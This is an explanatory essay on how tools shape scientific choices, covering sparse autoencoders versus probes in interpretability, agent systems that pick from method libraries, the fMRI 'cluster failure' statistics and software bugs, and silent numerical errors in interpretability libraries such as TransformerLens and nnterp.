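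A third comparison comes from a different group's benchmark, CLaS-Bench, which tests how well researchers can make a model answer in a chosen language. The simplest approach subtracts the average activation in other languages from the average in the target language and adds the difference to the model. This scored 84.5 when done directly on the activations and 42.3 when done with SAE features. But the direct version used layer 20 and the SAE version used layer 25, and the available tools limited the SAE version to layers for which a trained SAE existed. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore don't attribute the whole gap to SAEs.

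The SAE objective helps explain these results. It rewards accurate reconstruction with few features, without reference to harmful intent or any other target, whereas a probe trains on labelled examples of what the researcher wants to find. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a well-tuned probe when the target is known. They think SAEs are more attractive for discovering features people hadn't thought of, or for asking many questions of the same set.

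Researchers went in several directions. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), a Google DeepMind team described its shift away from reverse-engineering whole models and called on others to join. The team wanted to measure progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for real safety problems. It recommended "method minimalism", which means starting with prompting, steering, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and developing something more complex only when those fail. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that 30 to 60 full-time researchers were working this way. Lee Sharkey's group began to decompose models' weights instead of their activations.

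Others thought the reaction had gone too far. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga admits that SAEs leave about 20% of the variance in activations unexplained and had not helped in his own work. He still considers them the best attempt so far to find a model's concepts and would like more engineering work on them.

The tools adapted more easily than one might expect if the field were locked in. The posts listed in Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* show that the site added circuit tracing in June 2025, an explorer for more than 36,000 attention heads a year later, and a general interpretability engine in August 2026. The site also kept adding SAEs. Google released a second collection, Gemma Scope 2, after its team had lowered the priority of SAE research. According to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), the collection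 covers the full range of Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

Arthur's condition may explain why lock-in was weak here. Probes need almost no special software, so researchers who were disappointed with SAEs could easily switch to them. Weight decomposition is a stronger test of lock-in, because it had no stock of trained models, labels and web pages comparable to that of SAEs when Sharkey's group turned to it. If it proves better than SAEs on the same problems but few people adopt it, the case for lock-in would be much stronger.

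### Other explanations for the same choices

The same pattern may have arisen because researchers followed prestigious laboratories. Anthropic drew wide attention to SAEs with Golden Gate Claude, a version of its model that constantly mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge after researchers had turned up one feature. Google DeepMind made SAEs a main goal in 2024 and changed direction just as publicly in 2025. If researchers mostly followed the leaders, work on SAEs should have dropped soon afterwards. The 66 studies from 2026 in Lamsiyah's survey show no sign of a drop and fit better with researchers continuing to use tools that were still available. But many of those projects could have begun before the negative results, and Google DeepMind's release of Gemma Scope 2 gave researchers a different signal from its announcement.

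The influence of mentorship is harder to separate from that of tools. agarriga attributes much of the enthusiasm to Nanda's charisma and the many young researchers he mentored. Nanda also wrote TransformerLens, so a student of his who published on GPT-2 could have chosen that model because of his mentoring, the library or both. It would help to check whether former students who moved to groups with different software kept their old methods.

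Scientific promise can make a method popular without any hidden influence. In 2024 SAEs were a new answer to a problem that had blocked the field, and it made sense for many people to try them before anyone knew how they would compare with probes. At that stage, it is hard to tell whether people are following a trend or making a reasonable choice. Fair comparisons should make this easier to tell, because people who chose a method for its promise should drop it for the uses where it loses and keep it where it does well.

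TransformerLens 3.0 is close to a natural experiment on how tools affect the choice of models. In April 2026 it added many architectures at once, including some that had long been public. If missing support was holding researchers back, papers on those older models should become more common relative to papers on models of similar size that the library already covered. If computing power was the limit, the release should make little difference. However, developers tend to add popular models first, which would make the library look more influential than it is. Models that were added late because their design was awkward would make a cleaner comparison than models nobody had asked for.

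Even counting the papers takes care. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) searched Web of Science, a large database of academic papers, for "mechanistic interpretability" and got 24 results. Broader searches returned many papers on mechanistic explanations in medicine, including work on brain tumours. To get a usable count, people would need to read the methods sections, as Yeung did for fMRI, and record the model and library each paper used.

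### AI agents that choose from a library of methods

By 2026, AI systems were also choosing among these tools. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of agents that propose a hypothesis about a model, run an experiment, check the result and revise. The agents have a library of 32 interpretability methods in eleven families, including probing, activation patching, circuit discovery and SAEs. Each method comes with working code, instructions, and notes on how it tends to fail and what to try next. The agents look for ideas in a database of about 13,000 studies on the mechanisms of AI models.

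This puts all four steps of the explanation into one system. An agent can use the methods in the library with almost no effort, but it has to write any other method from scratch. In one project, the agents tried to make Evo 2, a model that generates DNA, produce sequences for proteins with more helical structure. They searched the feature descriptions of an existing SAE for Evo 2, found a feature related to helices and turned it up. Across 900 sequences, the predicted helical content rose from 43.8% to 56.6%, while turning up a random feature brought no improvement. This was a sensible use of an SAE, and it depended on someone having already trained and labelled one.

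In another project, the system studied how models keep facts separate from other people's false beliefs. It used Pythia and OLMo, two families of small open models, this time for a scientific reason. Their developers have published weights from throughout training, so the agents could follow the relevant attention heads as they formed.

A fixed library can also widen the choice of methods. The team asked Mechanist and Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, to design and run tests of claims from 16 recent interpretability papers without seeing the papers themselves. Three human experts rated Mechanist's work about 9 to 13% higher on each of four criteria. When one experiment called for Recursive Feature Machines, Mechanist used them, while Claude Code substituted contrastive activation addition, a simpler way of steering a model with the difference between two sets of examples. An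 agent without a library still favors some methods, and in this case that led Claude Code to run a different experiment from the one it was supposed to run.

Wang and colleagues also measured whether the database made the agents' ideas more varied. They turned each hypothesis into a vector h_i, found the average c of all n vectors, and computed the mean distance from it:

D = (1/n) Σ ‖h_i − c‖

Without the database, the hypotheses were closer together, and their variety stopped growing sooner as more were added. This measures the range of topics but provides little evidence about methods, because a hypothesis about chemistry and one about grammar could be far apart on this scale and still lead to the same patching experiment.

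The database's blog posts come mainly from Anthropic and Goodfire, an interpretability company, so what the agents read partly reflects the influence of prominent laboratories. The system also adds its confirmed findings to the database for later rounds. In Arthur's terms, each use of a method can then raise its value for the next agent, even without a tutorial or a persuasive mentor.

AI may also weaken lock-in by making new tools easier to write. Larson is developing a tool that uses Claude to draft the code TransformerLens needs for each new architecture, work that had delayed its support for new models. Mechanist saves its experimental plans and results in files, so researchers should be able to count how often its agents use each of the 32 methods and how often they write a method outside that set.

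## How flawed cluster statistics spread through fMRI research

By the 2010s most fMRI studies used cluster tests, and nearly all of these tests relied on the same assumptions about noise. In *Cluster failure* (2016), Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson checked the tests against real brain scans. They found that SPM, FSL and AFNI could all produce false positives far more often than the 5% their users expected. They also found a programming error in AFNI. The two problems spread through the literature in different ways and did very different amounts of damage, though the press soon treated them as one.

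### What a cluster test assumes about noise

A cluster test needs a size limit set so that noise alone produces a larger cluster somewhere in the brain in only 5% of analyses. If the software underestimates how large noise clusters get, it sets the limit too low and reports noise as activation more often than that.

SPM and FSL calculate the limit from random field theory, while AFNI's program 3dClustSim simulates noise and measures the clusters. For many years, both approaches assumed that noise is equally smooth all over the brain, and that the correlation between two points falls with their distance r along a Gaussian curve:

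f(r) = exp(−r² / 2b²)

If b is 5 millimetres, the correlation is 0.61 at a distance of 5 millimetres, 0.14 at 10 and only 0.0003 at 20. Real fMRI noise stays correlated over longer distances. AFNI's developers, Cox, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *FMRI Clustering in AFNI*, got a good fit by mixing in a second curve with a longer tail:

h(r) = a·exp(−r² / 2b²) + (1 − a)·exp(−r / c)

With b = 5, c = 10 and a = 0.6, the correlation at 5 millimetres is 0.61, the same as under the Gaussian curve, but at 20 millimetres it is 0.05, about 160 times the Gaussian figure. Someone who looked only at adjacent voxels would hardly notice that the Gaussian curve was wrong.

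The long tail matters most at loose thresholds. At p = 0.01, noise clusters are large, and correlation over long distances helps them grow. At p = 0.001 they are small, so correlation over short distances matters more, and the Gaussian curve is about right at those distances. Cox and colleagues computed the size limit with both curves for scans of 198 people. The long-tailed curve gave much larger limits at p = 0.01 but made far less difference at p = 0.001.

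The assumption that smoothness is equal across the brain was also wrong. Eklund and colleagues mapped the false clusters for their 2015 preprint and found them most often in the posterior cingulate, a region towards the back of the brain, and least often in white matter. A single size limit for the whole brain doesn't allow for such differences.

### Resting scans as data with no true effect

To measure how often a test gives false positives, researchers need data with no true effect. Simulated noise is easy to generate, but a simulation that assumes the Gaussian curve can't show that the curve is wrong. Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson note in their preprint that researchers had rarely used real data, probably because scanning is expensive. The three could use real data because other laboratories had put their scans in open archives. Eklund had already used 1,484 such scans to test how SPM analyses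 one person at a time, but it wasn't clear whether the problems he found would also affect group studies.

The 2016 study used resting-state scans of 499 healthy volunteers, who lay in the scanner without a task. Of these, 198 were scanned in Beijing, 198 in Cambridge and 103 in Oulu, Finland. For a two-sample test, the team drew 20 or 40 people at random, split them into two equal groups and looked for differences. Both groups came from the same healthy population, so any significant cluster was a false positive.

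For a one-sample test, which looks for activation within a single group, the team analyzed the data as if everyone had done a task. The preprint lists four made-up schedules. Two alternated equal blocks of activity and rest, lasting 10 seconds in one schedule and 30 in the other. The third had a two-second event followed by six seconds of rest, and the fourth had events and rests of random length. Since nobody was doing these tasks, activity in no part of the brain should have followed the schedule.

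The preprint used data from only the 396 people from Beijing and Cambridge. It combined these two sites with the four schedules, four widths of smoothing, two sample sizes and two types of test, for 128 combinations. The team ran each combination 1,000 times in each of five group-analysis programs from the three packages, with each of three kinds of threshold, for a total of 1,920,000 analyses. Adding Oulu to the same design brings the total to 2,880,000, or about 3 million.

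The familywise error rate for each setting was the share of the 1,000 analyses that contained any significant result. With that many analyses, a test that works as intended should usually have a rate between 3.65% and 6.35%.

### What the 3 million analyses found

With a cluster-defining threshold of p = 0.01, the highest false-positive rate was 70%, compared with 60% in the preprint, which used a smaller sample. Most settings produced lower rates, but these were still too high. Cox and colleagues reviewed the published results and found that most of the parametric rates were between 15% and 40% at this threshold, and between 5% and 15% at p = 0.001.

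Voxelwise tests kept false positive rates at or below 5%, often well below, so they probably miss real effects. Permutation tests had rates close to 5% in all the two-sample comparisons, but they sometimes failed in one-sample tests, with rates as high as 40%.

The team also tested a popular rule of thumb that accepts any cluster of at least 10 voxels at p = 0.001. In the preprint, between 50% and 90% of analyses without a true effect contained such a cluster, in every program except one. Cox and colleagues consider this unsurprising because Lieberman and Cunningham had worked out the 10-voxel rule on one dataset with much larger voxels. Ten of the two-millimetre voxels in the new study have the same volume as only 1.3 of the original voxels.

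The exception was FLAME1, the option FSL recommended for group analysis, whose error rate often stayed below 5% even at p = 0.01. FLAME1 estimates how much the true effect varies between people and doesn't allow a negative estimate. In resting data the true effect is zero in everyone, so the variation is also zero, and any error in the estimate makes it too high and the test too cautious. When the team compared groups that had done a real task, FLAME1's error rate was about the same as that of FSL's simpler method. Tests on resting scans may therefore understate some programs' error rates in ordinary use.

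A familywise error rate of 70% doesn't mean that 70% of published findings are false. It is the chance of at least one false cluster somewhere in the brain. If false clusters arise independently, with an average of λ per map, that chance is

1 − e^(−λ)

A rate of 70% then corresponds to about 1.2 false clusters per map, a rate of 30% to about 0.36, and the intended 5% to about 0.05. So even in the worst setting, a study that reported ten clusters might have only one or two false ones. A study whose only result was one small cluster would be more doubtful, even at 30%.

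### The coding error in 3dClustSim

AFNI had a separate fault. 3dClustSim fills a grid with random numbers, smooths them to match the real data, applies the cluster-defining threshold and records the sizes of the clusters that form. Smoothing averages neighbouring values, which reduces their variance, so the program rescales the smoothed grid to restore a variance of 1.

The rescaling mishandled the edges of the grid, where the smoothing averaged in zeros from outside. If each smoothed value is the mean of three independent random numbers with a variance of 1, its variance is 1/3. At the edge, where one of the three numbers is a zero, the variance is only 2/9, so no single scaling factor is right for both places. The program therefore calculated size limits that were slightly too low. Wider smoothing drew in more zeros and made the error worse.

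The fault had been in the program for 15 years when Eklund and Nichols reported it to AFNI's developers. Cox fixed it on 12 May 2015 by simulating a larger grid and cutting off the edges after smoothing. AFNI's public changelog lists the fix as "MINOR" and credits Eklund and Nichols.

Cox and colleagues later repeated part of the study with both the old and the corrected versions of the program. The error had raised false-positive rates by at most about 3 to 5 percentage points at p = 0.01, and by 1 to 2 points at 0.001. Even with the corrected program, they found the rates at p = 0.01 "still far too high". Most of the excess came from AFNI's assumption about noise, which the other packages shared.

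Much of the press missed this distinction. *False-Positive fMRI Hits The Mainstream* (Neuroskeptic, 2016) collected headlines such as Wired's "Bug in fMRI software calls 15 years of research into question". The 15 years was the age of AFNI's small error, but the alarming 70% figure came from the shared assumptions, not from that error.

Switching packages did not protect researchers from this error, because SPM and FSL relied on the same mistaken assumptions about noise. Someone who doubted a cluster that SPM had found at p = 0.01 might have repeated the analysis in FSL, found the same cluster and felt reassured, even though the shared assumptions made that agreement weak evidence.

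The coding error also affected researchers who did most of their work in other packages. Stanford's *Big problems for common fMRI thresholding methods* (2015), a blog post from the university's Center for Reproducible Neuroscience, describes a growing number of papers that used FSL or SPM for most of the analysis and AFNI's 3dClustSim for the final correction. The post suggests that researchers were drawn to the tool because it gave "better results". It doesn't count these papers, and some researchers may have found 3dClustSim convenient. Many papers also left out the software version, so readers can't tell whether they used the faulty one.

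### The AFNI team's reply

In *FMRI Clustering and False Positive Rates*, a letter to the journal, Cox, Chen and colleagues (2017) accepted that the Gaussian assumption was wrong and had real consequences, but they objected to two other things.

Cox and colleagues first disputed the statement in *Cluster failure* that AFNI's error rates were "particularly high". AFNI, SPM and FSL's simpler method all had similar ranges of error rates, even though the study had used the faulty version of 3dClustSim. The evidence that AFNI set unusually low size limits came from a single setting, in which AFNI's error rate was about 30% and SPM's about 20%. In other settings AFNI did better than the rest. Part of the gap in cluster sizes came from different definitions of a cluster. The study ran AFNI with an option that joined only voxels that share a face, while SPM also joins those that share an edge and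 FSL those that touch at a corner. Cox and colleagues seem to be right, since their evidence is the study's own published results.

They also called the conclusions "unnecessarily alarmist" because the authors had stressed the 70% maximum from more than 3,000 results. They pointed out that, by the same standard, the permutation test's error rate was "up to 40%". A median or typical range describes ordinary practice better than a maximum, but the typical range at p = 0.01 was still three to eight times the intended 5%.

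AFNI's developers then added the long-tailed noise curve to 3dClustSim, which lowered error rates but often left them above 5%, especially for tasks with long blocks. They also added a permutation test to their main group-analysis program, and the test's error rates stayed close to 5% in their simulations. This meant all three packages had a permutation option.

### How many papers were affected

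*Cluster failure* originally stated that its results "question the validity of some 40,000 fMRI studies". That was roughly the size of the entire fMRI literature. Nichols wrote on his NISOx blog that it was the one number he regretted, and he made a rough estimate of how many papers had used the worst setting:

| Step | Share | Papers left | Source of the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI papers in PubMed, July 2016 | | 40,000 | 42,158 search results, rounded down |
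| Contain original data | 0.80 | 32,000 | 241 of 300 papers from 2007–2012 |
| Correct for multiple comparisons | 0.59 | 18,880 | the same review |
| Use cluster tests | 0.79 | 14,915 | Woo's survey of papers from 2010–2011 |
| Use a threshold of 0.01 or looser | 0.24 | 3,580 | 115 of 480 studies in Woo's survey |

This is about 9% of all the papers, or 11% of those with original data. The estimate is based on two samples from a few years, which may not represent the 1990s or the journals that Woo's survey left out. It includes some studies that avoided the problem by using permutation, but leaves out the milder excess of false positives at p = 0.001.

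The same figures suggest that about 13,000 papers with original data made no correction for multiple comparisons, more than three times the number that used the worst cluster setting. Some may have tested only a small region of the brain, where less correction is needed, but Nichols thinks very few needed no correction. So flawed software probably wasn't the largest source of false positives in the field.

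The estimate also gives a rough idea of how many papers AFNI's coding error could have affected. Of the 480 studies in Woo's counts, 57 used AFNI, and 18 of those used a threshold of 0.01 or looser. If the same proportions held across the 14,915 papers with cluster tests, about 1,800 would have used AFNI, and about 560 of those would have used the looser thresholds, where the error mattered most. The real number could be higher because some people used AFNI's 3dClustSim tool with other software, or lower because not every AFNI study used it.

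The authors asked the journal, PNAS, to correct the sentence about 40,000 studies. PNAS first declined because the request concerned interpretation rather than fact, but it agreed in July 2016. The corrected sentence refers to "a number of fMRI studies" and "weakly significant" results. By then the original figure had spread through the popular press and Twitter.

In 2018 Eklund and colleagues repeated the estimate with a narrower search, which found about 23,000 papers, and arrived at 2,573 in the worst setting. Their calculation omits the step for original data, and applying the same 0.80 as before would reduce the result to about 2,060. The other shares are the same, so the difference from Nichols's 3,580 comes entirely from the search and this missing step.

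### The critics and the 2018 reply

Flandin and Friston (2017), in *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, defended random field theory on behalf of SPM. They argued that its formulas for cluster size are approximations that hold only at high thresholds, so a failure at p = 0.01 was well known and consistent with the theory. They reran the two-sample test on the Beijing scans at SPM's usual, stricter threshold of p = 0.001 and got acceptable error rates. They also suggested a rule of thumb that a threshold is probably too low if clusters have more than one peak.

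The method's developers may have known the limitation well. Many users were evidently unaware of it or ignored it, since about a quarter of the cluster studies in Woo's survey used a threshold of 0.01 or looser.

Flandin and Friston also objected to the one-sample tests, because the original study gave everyone the same made-up schedule. If the signal drifted similarly in every scan, for example while the scanner was settling at the start, the drift could match the schedule by chance. The test would then detect something that was really in the data. They wrote that sharing the schedule was arguably "a mistake", and noted that permutation tests had also failed in some of these cases. Slotnick objected that the schedules with short events were unrealistic and that resting brains aren't free of activity. Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017), in a commentary also titled *Cluster failure*, added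 that the results depend heavily on the voxel size to which the software resamples the scans, which the original study had left at 2 millimetres.

Eklund and colleagues replied to several of these points in 2018 with new analyses. They made two new schedules with longer rests and compared two pretend tasks instead of testing one against rest. One schedule randomised the order and timing for each person, so a drift common to all the scans could no longer line up with the task. The error rates did not fall, and if anything were slightly higher with the randomised schedule. The scanner's settling period didn't explain the errors either, because the archive had already removed the first five images of every scan.

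The critics were partly right about the permutation tests, though. The tests failed because of signals that many people's scans shared, such as those from a large vein at the top of the head. The Oulu scans were the worst affected, perhaps because their voxels had twice the volume of Beijing's. Using a program to remove such signals, and counting both increases and decreases in activity, the team brought the tests' false positive rates close to 5% for Beijing and Cambridge. For Oulu, they first had to retrain the program on hand-labelled examples from ten people.

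The same cleaning didn't fix FSL's standard cluster test, so physiological signals can't have been the only cause of its errors. This supports the original explanation about the noise curve and uneven smoothness. Flandin and Friston's result is also limited because they reran only a comparison between two groups. In one-sample tests on the Beijing scans, all the parametric methods had problems even at p = 0.001.

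Readers of an affected paper usually can't repeat the analysis, because few laboratories kept and shared their data. Eklund and colleagues advise the most skepticism toward uncorrected results and toward clusters defined at p = 0.01 that only just reached significance. They think large clusters with corrected p-values far below 0.05 could survive a better test.

A corrected p-value from these methods has to be very low to be reassuring. In 18,000 further analyses of resting scans, the team counted false positives at corrected levels of 5% and 1%. The 1% level should have produced a fifth as many as the 5% level, but it produced 69% as many. A p-value just under 0.01 is therefore only slightly more reassuring than one just under 0.05.

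### The error in GingerALE

Nichols recommends meta-analysis to find out which effects hold up when single studies are unreliable. But GingerALE, the most common program for this, had two coding errors in its correction for multiple comparisons, both of which made the thresholds too lenient. Its developers, Eickhoff, Laird and colleagues, reported the errors in *Implementation errors in the GingerALE Software*. They fixed the one in the false-discovery-rate correction in version 2.3.3, in 2015, and the one in the cluster-level familywise correction in version 2.3.6, in April 2016. A meta-analysis from an affected version could combine false positives from the original papers and add new ones.

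The developers advised users to repeat their analyses in the new version and compare the results. Belyk, Brown and Kotz (2017) did this in *Demonstration and validation of Kernel Density Estimation for spatial meta-analyses* for a study that Belyk and Brown had published in 2014. The earlier study compared the brain areas that respond to emotion in a speaker's tone of voice with those that respond to its linguistic use, as when a rising tone marks a question. The corrected program still found all the main areas for each, but none of the differences between the two, so the analysis no longer gave evidence that the brain handles them separately.

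## Silent errors in interpretability libraries and how fixes reach users

Interpretability libraries can also give wrong numbers without crashing or printing a warning. The source of these errors depends largely on how a library gets its models. Reimplementations, such as TransformerLens 1 and 2, can differ numerically from the original model. Wrappers, such as NNsight, nnterp and TransformerLens 3.0, should match it, but changes to the original code may also change the researcher's experiment.

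### Errors in a reimplementation

The first two versions of TransformerLens ran every model through a single transformer implementation written by the library's developers. Larson calls this design beautiful in theory, but says any difference from Hugging Face's version was a latent source of bugs.

Some of these bugs appear in Ecosyste.ms' *TransformerLensOrg/TransformerLens issues and pull requests*, a copy of the project's public list of problems and code changes. Its 100 most recent entries cover about four months up to February 2025, and the project labeled this kind of problem "implementation-inaccuracy". One report with that label is about a possible error in the order of Gemma 2's attention layers. Gemma 2 alternates between layers that can attend to the whole text and layers that can look back only 4,096 tokens. Both kinds do the same thing on shorter prompts, so most experiments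 would never reveal a swap. Another entry corrects the position encoding for the Llama 3.1 models.

Version 2.10.0, released in the same period, "greatly improves model implementation accuracy", according to TransformerLens' *Releases*. This helped new experiments, but it also meant that earlier versions had been less accurate. Researchers can't tell from change titles such as "Remove einsum in forward pass in AbstractAttention" whether the results in their finished papers would hold with the new version.

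### How TransformerBridge works

TransformerBridge, the new loading system in version 3.0, leaves Hugging Face's model in place. For each architecture, someone writes an adapter that matches the parts of the original code to a small set of general components: embedding, attention, MLP, normalisation and block. Researchers can then find a model's blocks under "blocks", whatever the original code calls them.

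The bridge then puts a hook at the entrance and exit of each component. When an activation reaches the attention component of the first block, it passes through the entrance hook, where the researcher can read or change it. Hugging Face's own attention code then processes it, and the result passes through the exit hook. If the researcher changes nothing, the model should compute exactly what it would without the bridge. One adapter serves every model with the same architecture, so 48 adapters could cover about 9,000 models.

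Adapters can still contain numerical mistakes. Architectures store weights differently, so an adapter often needs rules for splitting, reshaping or adjusting them, and it may have to copy settings from Hugging Face's configuration. A wrong rule can give a researcher the wrong query vectors for an attention head even though Hugging Face's code is correct.

Wrappers also pass on changes made without interpretability in mind. In the forum thread *GPT2Model model output inconsistency between different transformers versions*, a user reports upgrading Hugging Face's transformers library for security reasons and then getting different outputs from the same GPT-2 model on the same input. The outputs seemed to differ only at masked positions, which the model is supposed to ignore. But the user's classifier read those positions too, so its scores changed.

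Such changes may now arrive faster. With *pypi transformers 5.0.0*, Hugging Face moved from a minor release every five weeks to one every week so that people could use new models sooner.

### The change in transformers 4.54

Dumas gives the clearest example of an inherited error. Before version 4.54 of transformers, the layers of Qwen and Llama models returned a tuple, a Python container that holds separate items in a fixed order. Its first item was a tensor, or block of numbers, containing the activations that the layer passes on, so researchers wrote `output[0]` to get it. Starting with version 4.54, the layers returned a tensor instead of a tuple.

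Suppose a researcher runs 8 prompts of 20 tokens each through a model that represents each token with 4,096 numbers. The activations have the shape 8 × 20 × 4,096. In the old version, `output[0]` takes this whole tensor out of the tuple. In the new version, `output` is already the tensor, so `output[0]` takes its first slice, the 20 × 4,096 activations of the first prompt. Python uses the same square brackets for both operations and has no reason to object. The code that follows may or may not fail:

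| Code | Purpose | Before 4.54 | From 4.54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `output[0].reshape(-1, 4096)` | list the activations of every token | 160 × 4,096 | 20 × 4,096, first prompt only |
| `output[0][:] += v` | add a vector v at every token | changes 160 tokens | changes 20 tokens |
| `output[0][:, -1]` | read the last token of each prompt | 8 × 4,096 | 20 numbers, the last value at each token |
| `output[0][:, -1, :]` | read the last token of each prompt | 8 × 4,096 | error |

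The last two rows differ only in a comma and a colon, which are optional in the old version, but only one of these rows produces an error in the new version. The second row shows a common way of steering a model. If the vector raises a word's score by 4 points in each prompt, the average effect over eight prompts is 4 points in the old version and 0.5 in the new one. A researcher might well conclude that the vector has little effect. With a single prompt, the code in the first two rows still gives the right answer, so a quick trial on one sentence would not reveal the problem.

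A similar change caused an obvious failure in software from the chip maker NVIDIA. One of its examples replaced Llama's layers with faster ones, which still returned tuples. Hugging Face's code now treated the output as a tensor and called a function that tuples don't have (sbhavani, 2026, *fix(examples): te_llama compatibility with transformers >= 4.57*). The program stopped with an error message, and NVIDIA merged a fix on 26 January 2026, along with a file listing the exact library versions the example needed. The interpretability scripts ran without an error message because `[0]` works on both tuples and tensors.

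Researchers who read the release notes could easily have missed the change. Hugging Face's *pypi transformers 4.54.0* lists six breaking changes, none of which concerns what a layer returns. Elsewhere, the notes describe simplifying the code that handles attention weights and hidden states, which may have caused the change. The change didn't affect most users, because they call the whole model and never use a layer's output directly.

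nnterp's tests caught the problem on the first day. Dumas writes that it caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments, but doesn't name any or give a count, so it is hard to say whether wrong results reached published papers.

### Common causes of numerical divergence

TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence*, a guide for people who write adapters, lists the usual reasons a model's numbers differ from Hugging Face's. It lists them in order of frequency but gives no counts.

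Position encoding comes first. Many models use rotary encoding, which rotates pairs of numbers in each query and key by an angle that grows with the token's position. For pair i in a head of width d, the angle per position is

θᵢ = base^(−2i/d)

The base used in rotary position embeddings is 10,000 in early LLaMA models and 500,000 in Llama 3. For a pair of dimensions halfway through the attention head, the rotation is 0.01 radians per position with the first base and 0.0014 with the second. Between tokens 100 positions apart, that adds up to 1 radian or 0.14 radians. If the query and key pairs would otherwise line up, the rotation multiplies their contribution to the attention score by 0.54 with the old base and 0.99 with the new one. Loading Llama 3 with the old base therefore makes attention fall off too quickly with distance, though the model may still write passable text.

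Adapters can also mishandle grouped attention heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, 32 query heads share 8 sets of keys and values, and the first four query heads use the first set. If an adapter reshapes the weights in the wrong order, it might pair the first set with query heads 1, 9, 17 and 25 instead, and all the tensors would still have the right shapes.

Gemma models multiply each token's embedding, the list of numbers that initially represents it, by the square root of the model's width. The smallest Gemma 2 model has a width of 2,304, so the factor is 48. If an adapter omits this step, the residual stream starts 48 times too small. This barely affects the first layer, which normalises its input, but the layer then adds an output of normal size to the undersized stream. As a result, the original tokens have much less influence on later layers than they should.

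Gemma 2 also caps its scores. It replaces each final score z with

30 · tanh(z/30)

which turns a score of 10 into 9.6 and a score of 40 into 26.1. Without the cap, the gap between the two is 30 instead of 16.5, so the model looks much more confident than it really is. But the cap never changes the order of the scores, and the most likely word stays the same. A researcher who checks only whether the model still picks the right word won't notice that it is missing.

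### Rounding and real errors

Two correct programs rarely give identical results, because computers round after each step and the programs may add numbers in a different order. According to the TransformerLens guide, the largest difference between a bridge model's output and Hugging Face's is typically below 0.00005 in 32-bit arithmetic, and a difference of 0.0001 or more is suspicious. These limits apply to the plain version of the attention code. A faster version, SDPA, can produce differences of up to 0.0005 from rounding alone.

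The guide recommends repeating the comparison in 64-bit arithmetic when the cause of a difference is in doubt. A 32-bit number has 24 significant binary digits and a 64-bit number has 53, so rounding errors should shrink by a factor of about 2²⁹, or 500 million. If a difference of 0.00008 falls to around 10⁻¹³, it was caused by rounding, but if it stays at 0.00008, the two programs are computing different things.

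The test takes a lot of memory for large models. Each parameter needs 8 bytes, so the weights alone take 64 gigabytes for a model with eight billion parameters and 560 gigabytes for one with 70 billion. Researchers usually run such models in a 16-bit format, for which the guide accepts differences of up to 0.01. This is 200 times the usual 32-bit difference and makes a small error much easier to miss.

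Rounding error can also be mistaken for a finding. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) studied two models that take an image followed by a written request. Tokens in these models can't attend to later ones, so the request should not affect the image's activations. Removing the request left those activations unchanged in SmolVLM2 but changed them in Qwen3-VL, which suggested a real difference between the architectures.

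The team then replaced the request with meaningless filler of the same length. This moved the activations in the deepest layer by 2.60, more than removing the request had (2.06). Changing a prompt's length changes the shape of the batch, which changes the order in which the hardware adds 16-bit numbers. When the team padded all versions of a prompt to the same length, the difference was exactly zero in both models. The movements of 2.06 and 2.60 are more than 200 times the guide's limit of 0.01, so a limit for comparing two programs on the same input can't be used to compare prompts of different lengths.

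### What the automatic checks can miss

Besides the sanity checks mentioned earlier, nnterp tests whether skipping layers preserves the order of cause and effect. These tests are good at finding changes in a model's structure, such as the one in transformers 4.54. They wouldn't find a wrong rotary base, because the shapes would be right, the attention weights would still add up to 1, and interventions would still have effects. nnterp is unlikely to introduce that error because it runs Hugging Face's code, but it would pass the error on if Hugging Face made it.

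TransformerLens's `verify_models` program first compares a model's numerical output directly with that of the Hugging Face version. It then checks whether the hooks fire and gradients flow, whether weight processing (now optional) causes drift, and whether the model generates sensible text. It runs further checks on models that handle images or audio.

Short test prompts can miss some bugs. The guide suggests starting with a single token because most adapter bugs show up there, and its sample script for a quick comparison also uses one token. But a lone token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is 1 whatever the scores are. That test therefore can't detect a wrong rotary base or a missing cap on attention scores, even though position encoding is the most frequent cause on the guide's list. The guide then recommends 5 to 10 tokens, followed by longer prompts. Detecting the suspected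 mistake in Gemma 2's layer order would take a prompt of more than 4,096 tokens.

A hook can also be in the wrong place even when the model's output matches the original. Suppose a developer attaches the hook for a head's output one step too early, before the final projection. Reading a value doesn't change it, so the model's predictions still match Hugging Face's, and the hook still fires. The developer could compare the hook's value with the one in the original model, but Hugging Face doesn't expose several of these values, including queries, keys and MLP outputs. To check those, somebody has to add code to the original model by hand.

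Other errors occur in the layers beneath these libraries. *Silent Failures Beyond the 32-Bit Index Range* (2026) tested PyTorch on Apple's graphics processors with tensors of more than 2³² (about 4.3 billion) elements, and repeated 1,314 of the test runs on NVIDIA hardware. In 44 of these, the Apple hardware gave a wrong answer without an error, while the NVIDIA result was correct. Another 159 failed with an error only on Apple hardware. Few experiments on a laptop use tensors that large, though.

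Errors in one library can also affect the libraries built on it. *Batch vs single prompt outputs differ when using ReplacementModel*, by the user louislichen, describes one such error in circuit-tracer, a tool for finding circuits. A batch of prompts gave different results from the same prompts run one at a time, much like a problem already reported in TransformerLens. A proposed TransformerLens fix helped at first, but the discrepancy came back when the user ran circuit-tracer's own version of the model. Prompts in a batch usually differ in length, so software adds padding tokens to the shorter ones, and testing one prompt at a time doesn't reveal mistakes in handling these tokens.

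No library can check the scripts that researchers write around it. Zhang and colleagues found that one of their programs had saved activations in one order and labelled them in another, so nearly every row was labelled with the wrong example and layer. The mislabelled activations still had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the correct ones, presumably because activations in these models share a large common component.

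A second, more damaging mistake occurred when a script paired a list that had one entry per comparison with a list that had two entries per comparison. Python's `zip` function stops at the end of the shorter list without raising an error, so the script assigned comparisons to the wrong parts of the data (training, calibration or test). Fixing the mistake changed the numbers only modestly but reversed the project's central conclusion. The team noticed the mistake because it required two independent programs to compute every key quantity and agree.

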